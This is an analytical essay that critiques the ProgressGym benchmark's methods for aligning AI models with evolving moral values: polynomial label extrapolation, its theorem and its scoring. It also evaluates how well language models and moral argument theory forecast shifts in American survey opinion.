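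The sign of a forecast shows which answer to prefer, and its size shows how strongly. Standard RLHF and DPO have no setting for how strong a preference is, so Qiu and colleagues represent this by putting up to five copies of the question into the training data. This table covers every history that ends in +1, and all the signs are reversed for histories that end in −1.

| Oldest label | Middle label | Newest label | Linear forecast, one century ahead | Quadratic forecast, two centuries ahead | Training data from the quadratic forecast |
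|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 copy, slavery is wrong |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +11 | 5 copies, slavery is wrong |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +17 | 5 copies, slavery is wrong |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 | 5 copies, slavery is acceptable |

The quadratic algorithm gives strange results when a reform lasts. In the first century after people turn against slavery, it trains the AI hard against slavery. In the second, it trains the AI just as hard in favour, although people have not changed their minds. In the third, it goes back to one copy against.

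The linear forecast always has the same sign as the current label, because doubling that label outweighs subtracting the previous one. Using it amounts to following people's current values, with extra weight on answers that have just changed. The quadratic forecast sometimes differs in sign from the current label, but only when it returns to the answer people gave two centuries earlier. If every century so far has accepted slavery, both forecasts are −1. So on any single question, neither method can predict a reform before people have made it.

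Extrapolation could still anticipate some changes in human values. The AI trains on all the questions together, so extra copies of recent reforms might shift its answers on related matters that people have not yet reconsidered. Whether this happens depends on how the language model generalises, which the formula does not control.

Qiu and colleagues argue that extrapolation removes the AI's locking effect, because the AI always acts on a prediction of what human values would have been without the AI. This holds only if the labels come from people whom the AI has not influenced. If the AI has already stopped them from changing their minds, the last three labels are identical, and the quadratic forecast equals the current label because its weights sum to 1 (3 − 8 + 6).

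### The theorem and where it fails

Extrapolating labels changes only the training data, takes fewer than twenty lines of essential code, and works with any method that learns from preferences. Qiu and colleagues offer a theorem to show that extrapolating labels is equivalent to extrapolating the whole training objective, which is a more principled approach.

Let F(ω; θ) be the DPO loss, or the reward in RLHF, that a model with parameters θ gets on the labels ω. According to the theorem,

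F(ω̃₍ₙ₊ₖ₎; θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ · F(ωⱼ; θ)

where ω̃ is the set of extrapolated labels, the sum runs over the last M + 1 centuries, and each cⱼ is the weight that century j has in the polynomial forecast. For M = K = 2 these are the weights 3, −8 and 6. In other words, someone could calculate how well a given model does on each century's labels, draw a polynomial through those scores, and read off its value K centuries ahead. Training on the extrapolated labels is supposed to give the same number for every possible model.

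The cap of five copies breaks this equality, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this by leaving the cap out of the proof. A forecast of 17 should get 17 copies but gets five. With the cap, every question whose answer has changed within the last three centuries gets five copies, and every other question gets one.

Even without the cap, the proof has another gap in the DPO case. The DPO losses for opposite preferences do not cancel, but the proof treats one preference as the exact negative of the other. Let x measure how strongly the AI has come to favour the +1 answer since training began. The loss is ℓ(x) = log(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a label of +1 and ℓ(−x) for a label of −1. If the label has just changed from −1 to +1, the linear forecast is +3, so training uses three copies of the +1 preference, with a total loss of 3ℓ(x), whereas the theorem requires 2ℓ(x) − ℓ(−x).

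At the start of training, when x = 0, both expressions have a slope of −1.5, so they push the AI equally hard. The loss on three copies later levels off near zero once the AI clearly favours the answer, but the expression in the theorem keeps falling without limit, so training on it would never stop pushing the AI toward the answer. Training on three copies is therefore safer than the procedure it is meant to match. The match is even less close for RLHF, because a reward model is itself trained, and there is no reason for its scores to be a weighted sum of those from earlier reward models.

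### A mismatch in the order

The paper is inconsistent about what "order M" means. Its main text defines extrapolated labels by the condition ∇ᴹω̃ = 0, where ∇ is the backward difference (the current label minus the previous one) and M is the number of times it is applied. When M = 1, the next label equals the current one, so the method is just a lifelong algorithm.

The theorem and its proof use the condition ∇ᴹ = 0 for a polynomial of order M, but the correct condition is ∇ᴹ⁺¹ = 0. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 come from a second-order polynomial. Their first differences are 3, 5, 7 and their second differences are 2, 2, so the third difference is the first to be zero. A footnote describes lifelong algorithms as extrapolation of order zero. This is correct with the corrected condition, but the printed one would set every label to zero when M = 0.

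The worked examples above follow the theorem. If the experiments followed the printed condition instead, the forecast for K = M = 2 would be 3wₙ − 2w₍ₙ₋₁₎. A reform that had lasted two centuries would get +1 instead of −5, and the AI would never turn against it. A new reform would get +5, which matches the maximum number of copies, perhaps by coincidence, so the cap would never have any effect.

Qiu and colleagues treat first-order extrapolation and lifelong alignment as different methods and report different scores for them. This is weak evidence for the theorem's version, because two training runs of the same method can also score differently. PKU-Alignment's documentation names the extrapolative programs and describes how they interact with the test, but it doesn't give the formula. Checking the order in the source code should come before explaining the scores, because the order determines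 whether the "quadratic" algorithm ever forecasts a reversal.

### What the labels leave out

Suppose the probability that a proxy condemns slavery is 10 percent in one century, 25 percent in the next and 40 percent in the third. A straight line through the last two figures reaches 55 percent a century later. But if each label records only the proxy's more likely answer, all three labels are −1, and so is the forecast. ProgressGym already estimates probabilities like these to calculate value vectors, so an algorithm could extrapolate them instead. Converting them to log-odds first, log(p / (1 − p)), would keep forecasts between 0 and 100 percent, and would give 57 percent in this example.

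Labels can also change when values have not. If a proxy is almost evenly split on a question, a small difference in training could turn a +1 into a −1. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises the same concern about living people. Developers usually collect preferences in a single session, which may not capture a lasting view if people's moral preferences are unstable. Asking the same people again over time would show whether and how their answers change.

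Extrapolation makes this problem worse. If each label has an independent random error of the same typical size, the error in the linear forecast is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 times as large. For the quadratic forecast, it is √(3² + 8² + 6²), or about 10.4 times as large. The cap limits the effect of these errors, but it also gives five copies to a question on which the proxy varies at random and one copy to a question on which people have agreed for three centuries.

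A parabola will pass exactly through any three labels, so a perfect fit to past labels is no evidence that it can forecast future ones. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues list predictive, as opposed to explanatory, power as a key challenge for learning from data. The fixed questionnaire also rules out new moral concepts, because the algorithm can only choose between two prewritten answers.

### What could replace the polynomial

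Among time-series methods, a state-space model would suit the decision problem well, because it treats each answer as a noisy measurement of hidden values and estimates how much of a change is real. One reversed label would shift the forecast a little, and several reversals on related questions would shift it more. The model could also assume that trends weaken with time, as forecasters often do when they have little data. It would still have only nine centuries of data, and its forecasts might be close to "no change".

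A model of causes could go further. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe one built at Google DeepMind for a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a list of numbers, V, which changes at each step as follows:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random exploration + w₁(N − V) + α(M − V) + w₂(E − V)

N is the average of the values of the person's neighbours in a social network. M is the assistant's estimate of the person's values, which lags behind them because the assistant updates it gradually. E is the set of values that would serve people best under current conditions. It drifts in small random steps and sometimes jumps, for example after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. The weights w₁, α and w₂ set how strongly the person responds to neighbours, the assistant and experience.

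This equation gives a very different forecast for a recent reform. If we keep only the last term, with w₂ = 0.5, and conditions change so that the best value moves from −1 to +1, a person's value goes from −1 to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, levelling off as it approaches +1. A parabola through −1, 0 and 0.5 gives 0 two steps later instead of the correct 0.875, because a parabola turns back after it levels off.

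The model also simulates many people, whereas ProgressGym has one respondent per century. A simulated population can contain an abolitionist minority that grows by persuading its neighbours. In some of the older opinion models that Tomašev and colleagues build on, people stay partly attached to their original views, so disagreement persists. In others, people listen only to those with similar views, and the population splits into groups.

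If conditions really drift at random, nobody can forecast them. Researchers could mainly predict how people catch up with past changes and how neighbours influence each other. To use the model on history, they would need evidence for E that doesn't come from the moral opinions they want to predict. Income is one candidate, given Robin Hanson's argument that richer nations hold more liberal values.

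Tomašev and colleagues measure only how well values fit current conditions. They don't claim that well-fitting values are right, and they note that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary.

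## Scoring the methods on nine centuries of history

In both PG-Follow and PG-Predict, history follows its recorded course whatever the AI does. The two tests differ only in which centuries' proxies the program compares the AI with after each round of training.

### How the tests keep score

PG-Follow compares the AI with the current century and adds up the results:

U = Σₙ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Here φ(ŝₙ) is the value vector of century n's proxy, φ(θₙ) is the AI's value vector after its training in that century, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. A perfect follower scores 1 in every round. Qiu and colleagues give the full score as 8, which implies eight rounds even though there are nine centuries.

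PG-Predict gives more weight to later centuries:

U = Σₙ Σₘ maxₖ≥ₘ ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩

In each round n, for every century m, the program counts the AI's highest similarity to any century k that is either m or later. Suppose there were only three centuries, and two AI models had the following similarities to them at the end of a round.

| Similarity to centuries 1, 2 and 3 | Best match from century 1 on | From century 2 on | From century 3 on | Total |
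|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The two models have the same three similarities in a different order. The one closer to the final century scores higher because its 0.9 counts three times. The poor match with the second century doesn't lower either model's score, since each matches a later century better. An AI can therefore miss a century's values completely and still get a high score, as long as it resembles a later century.

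### The results

Qiu and colleagues tested lifelong following, linear extrapolation and quadratic extrapolation, each in an iterative and an independent version.

| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.579 | **7.034** | 23.251 | **31.683** |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 |
| Linear, iterative | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 |
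| Linear, independent | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 |
| Quadratic, iterative | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 |
| Quadratic, independent | **6.753** | 6.624 | **29.489** | 29.807 |

Iterative following with DPO, which makes no forecast, scored best on the prediction test and beat every extrapolative method on both tests. This is not very surprising, because "no change" is often hard to beat as a forecast, as economists have found with exchange rates. The result is evidence against the linear and quadratic ways of extrapolating, but not much evidence about whether anyone could predict moral change. The linear forecast never differs in sign from people's current answer. If the code follows the paper's theorem, the quadratic forecast trains the AI against reforms in their second century. With DPO, the quadratic method came last on both tests.

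The DPO scores are also very close together. The best method had an average similarity to the current century of 0.879 per round, and the worst had 0.828. Both tests rank the six DPO runs in the same order, except that second and third place are swapped, and those two are only 0.008 points apart on PG-Predict. So PG-Predict seems to have measured nearly the same thing as PG-Follow. This is to be expected if the proxies for different centuries have similar value vectors, since an AI that is close to one will be close to all of them.

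Qiu and colleagues report one score for each combination, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs, so we don't know how much a method's score would change if they ran it again. The linear method may offer a clue, because it is the same as lifelong following under the definition of extrapolation in the paper's main text. If the code uses that definition, the gaps between those two methods are due to chance. With DPO on PG-Follow, those gaps are 0.09 and 0.13 points, while quadratic extrapolation trails lifelong following by 0.36 and 0.29.

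All of these experiments used the models with 8 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing resources for the larger ones. PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* for the benchmark describes a setting that selects the 70-billion-parameter models instead. Anyone with about 150 gigabytes of graphics memory can rerun the smaller experiments. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a replication or a competing score. By May 2025, other users had made only three copies ("forks") of Qiu and colleagues' code repository.

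### The maximum on PG-Predict

Qiu and colleagues give the full score on PG-Predict as 45, but the printed formula gives a different maximum. With nine centuries, it adds up nine best matches per round, so the maximum would be 72 for eight rounds or 81 for nine. The paper's pseudocode also compares the AI with every century in every round. Nine rounds would give 45 if each counted only the current century and later ones (9 + 8 + … + 1). But the full score of 8 on PG-Follow implies eight rounds, and eight rounds that start with eight comparisons and lose one each time give 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36.

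The scores fit a maximum of 36 much better than the stated maximum of 45. Dividing the six DPO scores on PG-Predict by 36 gives average similarities between 0.828 and 0.880, each within 0.013 of the same method's average on PG-Follow. Dividing by 45 gives only 0.704 for the best method. The stated maximum therefore makes the AI look much worse at matching later centuries (70 percent of full marks) than the current one (88 percent), a gap that disappears if the maximum is really 36.

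The figure of 45 may be correct for PG-Coevolve, the test in which the AI influences people, because some scores there exceed 36. PKU-Alignment's documentation names the scoring functions but doesn't show their calculations, so checking the figure would require reading the source code.

### Runs that broke

The RLHF scores on PG-Follow range from 0.584 to 6.753, a far wider spread than the DPO scores. Repeated training sometimes destroyed the AI's ability to follow instructions, so it no longer gave usable answers to the questionnaire. Qiu and colleagues scored those rounds zero, a heavy penalty given that even random value vectors average about 0.75. The historical models may have lost the ability so easily because they had learned it from only about 3,000 examples.

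Qiu and colleagues don't report scores for individual rounds, but we can guess from the totals when each iterative run broke. Lifelong following with RLHF scored 3.579 on PG-Follow. No round can add more than 1, so at least four rounds must have worked. If exactly four did, they averaged 0.895, about the same as with DPO. An iterative algorithm continues from its latest model, so once the model is broken it probably stays broken. If the first four rounds worked and the rest failed, and PG-Predict makes eight comparisons in the first round, seven in the second and so on, then the working rounds contain 26 comparisons. At an average of 0.895, these would total 23.3, close to the actual PG-Predict score of 23.251.

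The same calculation comes close for the other two iterative runs.

| Iterative method with RLHF | PG-Follow score | Rounds that worked (inferred) | Average in those rounds | PG-Predict score this implies | Actual PG-Predict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 3.579 | 4 | 0.895 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Quadratic | 2.550 | 3 | 0.850 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Linear | 0.584 | 1 | 0.584 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

If this is right, these scores mostly reflect how long each model ran before failing. On PG-Predict they also depend heavily on when the failure happened, because a failure in the first round lowers the score by up to eight points and one in the last round lowers it by at most one. This could explain why iterative following beat independent following on PG-Predict with RLHF, even though it did worse on PG-Follow.

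Independent quadratic extrapolation, which scored highest with RLHF, probably got through all eight rounds, with an average similarity of 0.844. (If it had failed once, its average in the other seven would have been 0.965, higher than any DPO run achieved.) Lifelong following averaged higher in the four rounds it seems to have completed, although those were different centuries. So the quadratic method probably won because it didn't fail. Qiu and colleagues also credit its stability, which they attribute to the assumption of second-order stationarity behind its forecasts. But the iterative version makes the same assumption and apparently failed after three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

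### Three hypotheses

Qiu and colleagues draw three hypotheses from these scores and leave the testing of them to later research.

The paper reports that the best way to update the AI depends on the training method. RLHF generally does better with extrapolation and independent training, while DPO does better with following and iterative training. The pattern for DPO holds throughout both tests. For RLHF, independent training beat iterative training in five of six comparisons, probably because damage can't build up when each round starts afresh. The evidence that extrapolation helps RLHF is weaker. Extrapolation beat following in all four comparisons between independent runs but lost all four between iterative runs. On PG-Coevolve, neither extrapolative method finished with RLHF.

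They also suggest that DPO is better than RLHF for progress alignment, because it has no reward model that could introduce its own biases. DPO won 13 of 15 direct comparisons across the three tests, but in most of these the RLHF run seems to have broken at least once. For independent quadratic extrapolation, where it probably didn't, RLHF was slightly ahead on PG-Follow and DPO slightly ahead on PG-Predict. DPO's overall lead therefore looks more like a difference in stability than in bias, and better training settings might remove it.

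The last hypothesis concerns the order of extrapolation, which is zero for lifelong following, one for linear and two for quadratic. Qiu and colleagues suggest that as the order increases, scores either move steadily in one direction or have a single peak. They count a steady rise or fall in 7 of 10 settings, compared with 3.33 expected by chance (p = 0.01955). They call this only "an intuition pump", because they tested the hypothesis on the same scores that suggested it.

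There are other reasons to discount it. The ten settings are not independent, since PG-Follow and PG-Predict show the same pattern in all four settings they share. Counting each of those pairs once leaves four steady patterns out of six, and p rises to about 0.10. One of the four is PG-Coevolve with RLHF, where the two extrapolative runs produced no score. The three exceptions have their lowest score in the middle, which contradicts the hypothesis. Of the six possible orders of three different scores, four are steady or peak in the middle, so on average 6.67 of 10 settings would fit the hypothesis by chance, compared with the 7 observed.

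Qiu and colleagues are also surprised that linear extrapolation never came first, and take this as a hint of how complex moral progress is. But if the three methods were equally good, each would have about a one in five chance of never coming first, even with four independent columns of scores.

### What a better test would need

The most obvious omission from the table is a score for an AI that isn't retrained. The best algorithm added a lot if the thirteenth-century proxy, the AI's default starting point, would have scored 5 on PG-Follow without any training, but almost nothing if it would have scored 6.9. Random value vectors would score about 6, not far below the 6.238 of independent linear extrapolation with RLHF. Qiu and colleagues have already compared the thirteenth-century proxy with all the later ones, so they could calculate this baseline by adding up eight existing numbers. PKU-Alignment's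 *Quickstart* on implementing an experiment also describes a dummy algorithm for debugging, and an algorithm that leaves the AI unchanged would be about as easy to write.

An unmodified modern model, such as Llama 3, would be a useful second baseline, because a model can get full marks on PG-Predict by copying twenty-first-century values. If Llama 3 scored well, that would suggest the test measures modern values more than forecasting skill.

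A test of forecasting should also hold back some centuries. Researchers could choose the order of extrapolation and the maximum number of copies using the record up to 1800, then run the chosen method once on the last three centuries. They could also hold back questions, for example by training the AI on everything except questions about freedom, then checking whether its answers on freedom move in the right direction. Neither step removes the leakage from Llama 3. For periods after about 1700, researchers could avoid that leakage by using models trained from scratch on old texts.

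A step of one century is too long for many of the changes that interest moral historians. Slavery ended in most of the British Empire in the 1830s, in the United States in 1865 and in Brazil in 1888, all within one time step. Models for each decade since 1700 would give an algorithm more than thirty observations and might show whether a change speeds up, slows down or reverses. But each model would train on less text, and neighbouring decades would differ less, so random differences between models would matter more.

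Finally, the score should depend on how well the AI predicts change, and cosine similarity gives this little weight. Suppose a society's scores for loyalty, freedom and purity are (0.7, 0.5, 0.6) in one century and (0.7, 0.7, 0.5) in the next, and three AI models try to predict the second set from the first. One measure compares the direction of the predicted change with that of the real change, and gives 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite. Another is a skill score of the kind weather forecasters use, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error of predicting no change.

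| Prediction | Similarity to the next century | Direction | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: (0.7, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the real change: (0.7, 0.6, 0.55) | 0.995 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A change the wrong way: (0.7, 0.4, 0.65) | 0.953 | −1 | −1.25 |

All three predictions score very high on cosine similarity, including the one that gets the direction of change backwards. The other two measures separate the predictions clearly, and a prediction gets no credit on them for copying the present. It scores well if it matches the direction in which values actually moved, whether or not the change was an improvement.

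These measures depend on an accurate estimate of the real change. If two proxies trained separately on the same century differ as much as the proxies for neighbouring centuries do, an algorithm would be scored on how well it predicts noise. Researchers would need to train several proxies for each century to check this.

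## Testing forecasts of moral change against later surveys

The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same moral questions since 1972, and new results come out every few years. This makes it a harder test of a forecast than ProgressGym's century models. The answers come from thousands of people instead of one model with modern text in its training, and a language model can't have been trained on results published after its training ended. On some questions a forecaster also has almost thirty past results, compared with nine centuries in ProgressGym. But the survey covers one country and about fifty years, so it can't test forecasts of changes as slow as the end of slavery.

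Forecasting is also harder than filling gaps in the record. Kim and Lee (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on answers from 68,846 Americans between 1972 and 2021, then used it to estimate opinion in years when the survey omitted a question. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with real public opinion. To fill a gap, a model may draw on results from both before and after it, but a forecast can use only earlier results.

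### What language models predicted

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave language models past results for seventeen of the survey's questions and asked them to predict later results. The topics include same-sex relations, sex before marriage, marijuana, abortion, the death penalty, gun permits, women in politics, school prayer, government spending and trust in other people. For each question, Ghenis calculated the percentage of people who gave the more liberal answer. In a typical prompt, Ghenis told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021, listed the percentages by year, and asked for a single number for 2024. Ghenis compared the models with four simple methods. One repeated the last known value, one fitted a straight line to past values, and the other two, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, are standard time-series methods that put more weight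 on recent changes.

In the test on past data, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted 2024 survey results from results up to 2010. Its predictions for sixteen questions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 value. It predicted the direction of change correctly on 14 of the 15 questions on which opinion moved. The sixteen questions don't include the one on same-sex relations, which later caused the most trouble.

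This model's training data end in September 2021, so they can't include the 2024 results but may include those from 2012 to 2018. A fair baseline would therefore use those earlier results too. Ghenis also gives the 2018 figures for five of the sixteen questions. For these five, predicting no change from 2018 would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the model. The model's forecasts for them were all within three points of the 2010 values, so even if its training data included the later results, they had little effect on its forecasts.

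Ghenis also reports that language models beat time-series methods by a factor of 2.2 on past data. The only detailed figures behind this are in *Simulating Values*, a book chapter about the same research, and cover forecasts from 2021 to 2024 by a newer model, GPT-4o. Its average error was 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for a straight line and 10.6 for the average of all past values. The factor of 2.2 therefore comes from the comparison with the historical average, and GPT-4o beat the straight line by a factor of 1.5. The historical average is a very weak baseline when opinion has been rising for decades. For same-sex relations, it was about 27 percent when the latest figure was 62 percent.

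The chapter doesn't report how accurate a forecast of no change from the 2021 values would have been. On the six questions for which Ghenis lists results for both years, that forecast would have missed by 3.3 points on average. GPT-4o's error of 4.8 points covers all seventeen questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that GPT-4o did better than a forecast of no change.

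GPT-4o's forecasts for 2024 are a clean test because its training data end in October 2023, and NORC, which runs the survey, collected the 2024 answers between April and December of that year, according to its report *America's Social Mirror* (2025). Ghenis's preprint gives individual forecasts for two questions. GPT-4o predicted that 73 percent of people would support legal marijuana, and 68.5 percent did. It predicted that 69 percent would see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, and 54.7 percent gave that answer. Both results were outside the ranges to which GPT-4o had assigned a 90 percent probability. Ghenis later widened the model's ranges by 21 percent to fit the 2024 results, so only a later survey can show whether the wider ranges are reliable.

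### One question from 1973 to 2024

The General Social Survey's question about same-sex relations offers four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". According to the counts on the survey's *homosex* page, 11 percent chose "not wrong at all" in 1973 and 13 percent in 1990. The figure then rose to 29 percent in 2000, 42 in 2010, 57 in 2018 and 62 in 2021. GPT-4o received these six values. The straight-line forecasts below use the same counts.

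| Forecast for 2024, made from data up to 2021 | Predicted | Error against the actual 55% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 points |
| Straight line through 2018 and 2021 | 67% | 12 points |
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7 points |
| Straight line fitted to the six values | 61% | 6 points |
| Straight line fitted to all 28 survey years | 56% | 1 point |

The straight line fitted to every survey year gave the closest forecast, but only by luck. Opinion hardly moved before 1990 and then rose quickly, so the line runs well below the recent figures. It would have predicted 53 percent for 2021, nine points too low. Methods that followed the recent rise more closely did worse because the rise had stopped.

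There were early signs of this. The survey's counts for 2022 give 61 percent, slightly below 2021. (*Simulating Values* gives 72 percent for 2022 and describes a 17-point collapse, which the counts don't support.) The polling company Gallup asks a similar question every year, and its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows a fall from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023. A forecaster who had looked at both surveys in late 2023 would have had reason to doubt the trend. Some of this data might have been in GPT-4o's training data, but the prompt asked it to answer as if it were 2021.

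### Testing the backlash explanation

Ghenis thinks the fall may be a backlash, in which gains for one side lead its opponents to organise and win people back. If so, the fall should be largest among the people those opponents are trying to reach.

| Answered "not wrong at all" | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 71% | −5 |
| Independents | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| Republicans | 43% | 36% | −7 |
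| Aged 18–29 | 79% | 69% | −10 |
| Aged 30–44 | 68% | 61% | −7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 61% | 51% | −10 |
| Aged 65 and over | 53% | 45% | −8 |

These figures are weak support for a backlash among Republicans. Republicans' acceptance fell by only two points more than Democrats', which could easily be sampling error, since about 2,600 people answered the question in 2021. The party figures also imply an overall fall of five points or less, instead of seven, so the mix of parties in the sample probably changed. The age figures are more informative. Young people's acceptance fell at least as much as anyone's, whereas a simple account of moral change would have opinion becoming more liberal as tolerant young people replace their elders.

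The change might also come from the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web during the pandemic, since people may be more candid about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is present. But NORC used the same mixture of web and face-to-face interviews in 2022 and 2024, and acceptance still fell by about six points between those years. Gallup found a similar fall in its own survey.

Gallup's results fit the backlash explanation much better. Between 2022 and May 2026, the share of Republicans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points, to 35 percent. Among independents it fell by 8 points, and among Democrats it hardly changed. Among all respondents, the share was 62 percent in 2026, the lowest since 2016, so the reversal has lasted longer than a single election year.

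A much larger dataset suggests a broader change too. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed tests that 2.5 million American volunteers took on a website between 2021 and 2024. The tests measure both the preferences people report and their automatic associations, inferred from how fast they sort words and pictures. Bias had mostly fallen from 2007 to 2020, and statistical forecasts predicted that this would continue. Instead, bias increased on all seven topics, including age, disability and body weight. The increase in bias about sexuality was strongest among conservatives, but across the topics younger people tended to show larger increases than older people. A campaign against gay rights can't easily explain why people became more biased about weight. The forecasts failed even though the same method, using data up to 2015, had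 correctly predicted the next few years.

Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, doubt that support has collapsed. They think many people concluded that gay and lesbian Americans had gained enough influence and needed less help. The share saying the country should do more for gay people's equal rights fell from 50 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025. That belief may explain the drop, but someone who thinks equality has been achieved has no obvious reason to start calling same-sex relations wrong.

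Cox and colleagues also describe how churches campaigned hard against gay rights in the 1990s and early 2000s, when acceptance was rising quickly. Organised opposition was therefore not enough to reverse the trend then, and a theory of backlash would have to explain why it succeeded in the 2020s. Until someone can specify in advance when opposition will succeed, "backlash" plausibly describes a turning point but is of little use for predicting one.

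### A theory of which opinions spread

Trend lines and language models can continue a pattern without explaining it. Researchers in Sweden have proposed an explanation, called moral argument theory, and used it to make forecasts. They divide moral arguments into those about harm, fairness and liberty, which most people find relevant, and those about loyalty, authority and purity, which mainly conservatives find relevant. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments of the first kind support it better than they support its opposite. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* uses same-sex marriage as an example. The case for it rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity, so support grew quickly. Both sides of the euthanasia debate have powerful arguments, and opinion on it moves more slowly.

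Suppose that half of all liberals and half of all conservatives hold an opinion with an argument advantage. When liberals hear the other side, 10 percent of those without the opinion adopt it, but only 5 percent of those who have it give it up, so the opinion spreads among liberals. Conservatives find both kinds of argument relevant and switch at 10 percent in either direction, so at first the share of conservatives who hold the opinion stays the same. But as more liberals come to hold it, conservatives hear arguments for it more often, and their share starts to rise too.

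The theory also gives an answer to Robin Hanson's objection that people learning rationally would not change their opinions along a predictable trend. If people only occasionally hear an argument that changes their minds, opinion can drift in one direction for decades even though the arguments stay the same.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, measured argument advantage by showing people a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights. People ticked the arguments that supported their own answer and those they expected the other side to use. If 60 percent tick a fairness argument for one side and 10 percent tick it for the other, the difference is 0.5. The argument advantage (AA) is the average of these differences over all the harm, fairness and liberty arguments, and it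 can range from −1 to 1. Supporters and opponents of an opinion give it nearly the same score. The forecast is then

logit(future share) = logit(current share) + (α + β · AA) · τ

where logit(y) is the log-odds, log(y / (1 − y)), and τ is the time ahead. The numbers α and β come from past trends across all the questions together, which makes them less sensitive to noise in any one question. The researchers estimated α as 0.00 and β as 0.24.

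They first checked how well the method would have predicted the 2018 General Social Survey, then published forecasts for the next survey before its results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Forecast | Moral argument theory | Past trend continued | No change |
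|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018, 63 questions | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 to 2018, 63 questions | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2018 to 2021, 60 questions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 questions tied to major events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The results for 2018 are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers measured argument advantage after most of the change had already happened, and people may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a view once it has become popular. The published forecast for 2021 avoids this problem. It beat a forecast of no change by a small but statistically significant margin and tied with a forecast that continued past trends. It got the direction of change right on 68 percent of questions, compared with 60 percent for the trend forecast.

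Strimling and colleagues then removed 14 questions about race, the police, and free speech for racists and for people who want a military takeover. Opinion on these had shifted sharply, probably because of the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. Without them, the theory predicted the direction of change correctly 76 percent of the time and did better than the trends. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it excludes the kind of sudden change that is hardest to forecast. They argue that the effects of such events fade while arguments continue to influence opinion, so the theory should do better over longer periods.

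### Tests of the theory outside the United States

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that go back to the 1980s. The researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments applied to each issue, and the two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly. In the preregistered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and the worldwide change in opinion was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues from another. With all the data, it was 0.63. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness.

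These correlations are large for such a simple measure, although they concern changes that had already happened. The theory also predicted some changes wrongly. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing immigration changed people's practical concerns, which the theory does not cover. The same kinds of argument also count against parents beating their children, but acceptance of this rose in the 35 countries with data.

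The theory's central assumption about persuasion has some experimental support. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested whether everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness while only conservatives respond to other moral arguments. The study gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues, and the results supported this pattern, though earlier experiments by other researchers had produced mixed results. Nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over decades, which the theory requires to forecast that far ahead.

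Other researchers are starting to test language models on international data. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) matches demographic groups and questions across successive waves of the World Values Survey, so that a model can learn how each group's answers change. Tests on these data could show whether a method that works for American opinion also works in countries where opinion has changed differently.

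### Slow trends, turning points and improvement

So far, forecasters have done best on familiar questions with a slow and steady trend, and even there they need several years to beat a forecast of "no change" by a large margin. They have failed at turning points. Moral argument theory predicted opinion on homosexuality well in 2021, with a typical error of about two points, but it cannot produce the later reversal because it predicts that an opinion with an advantage in arguments will keep gaining as long as the arguments stay the same.

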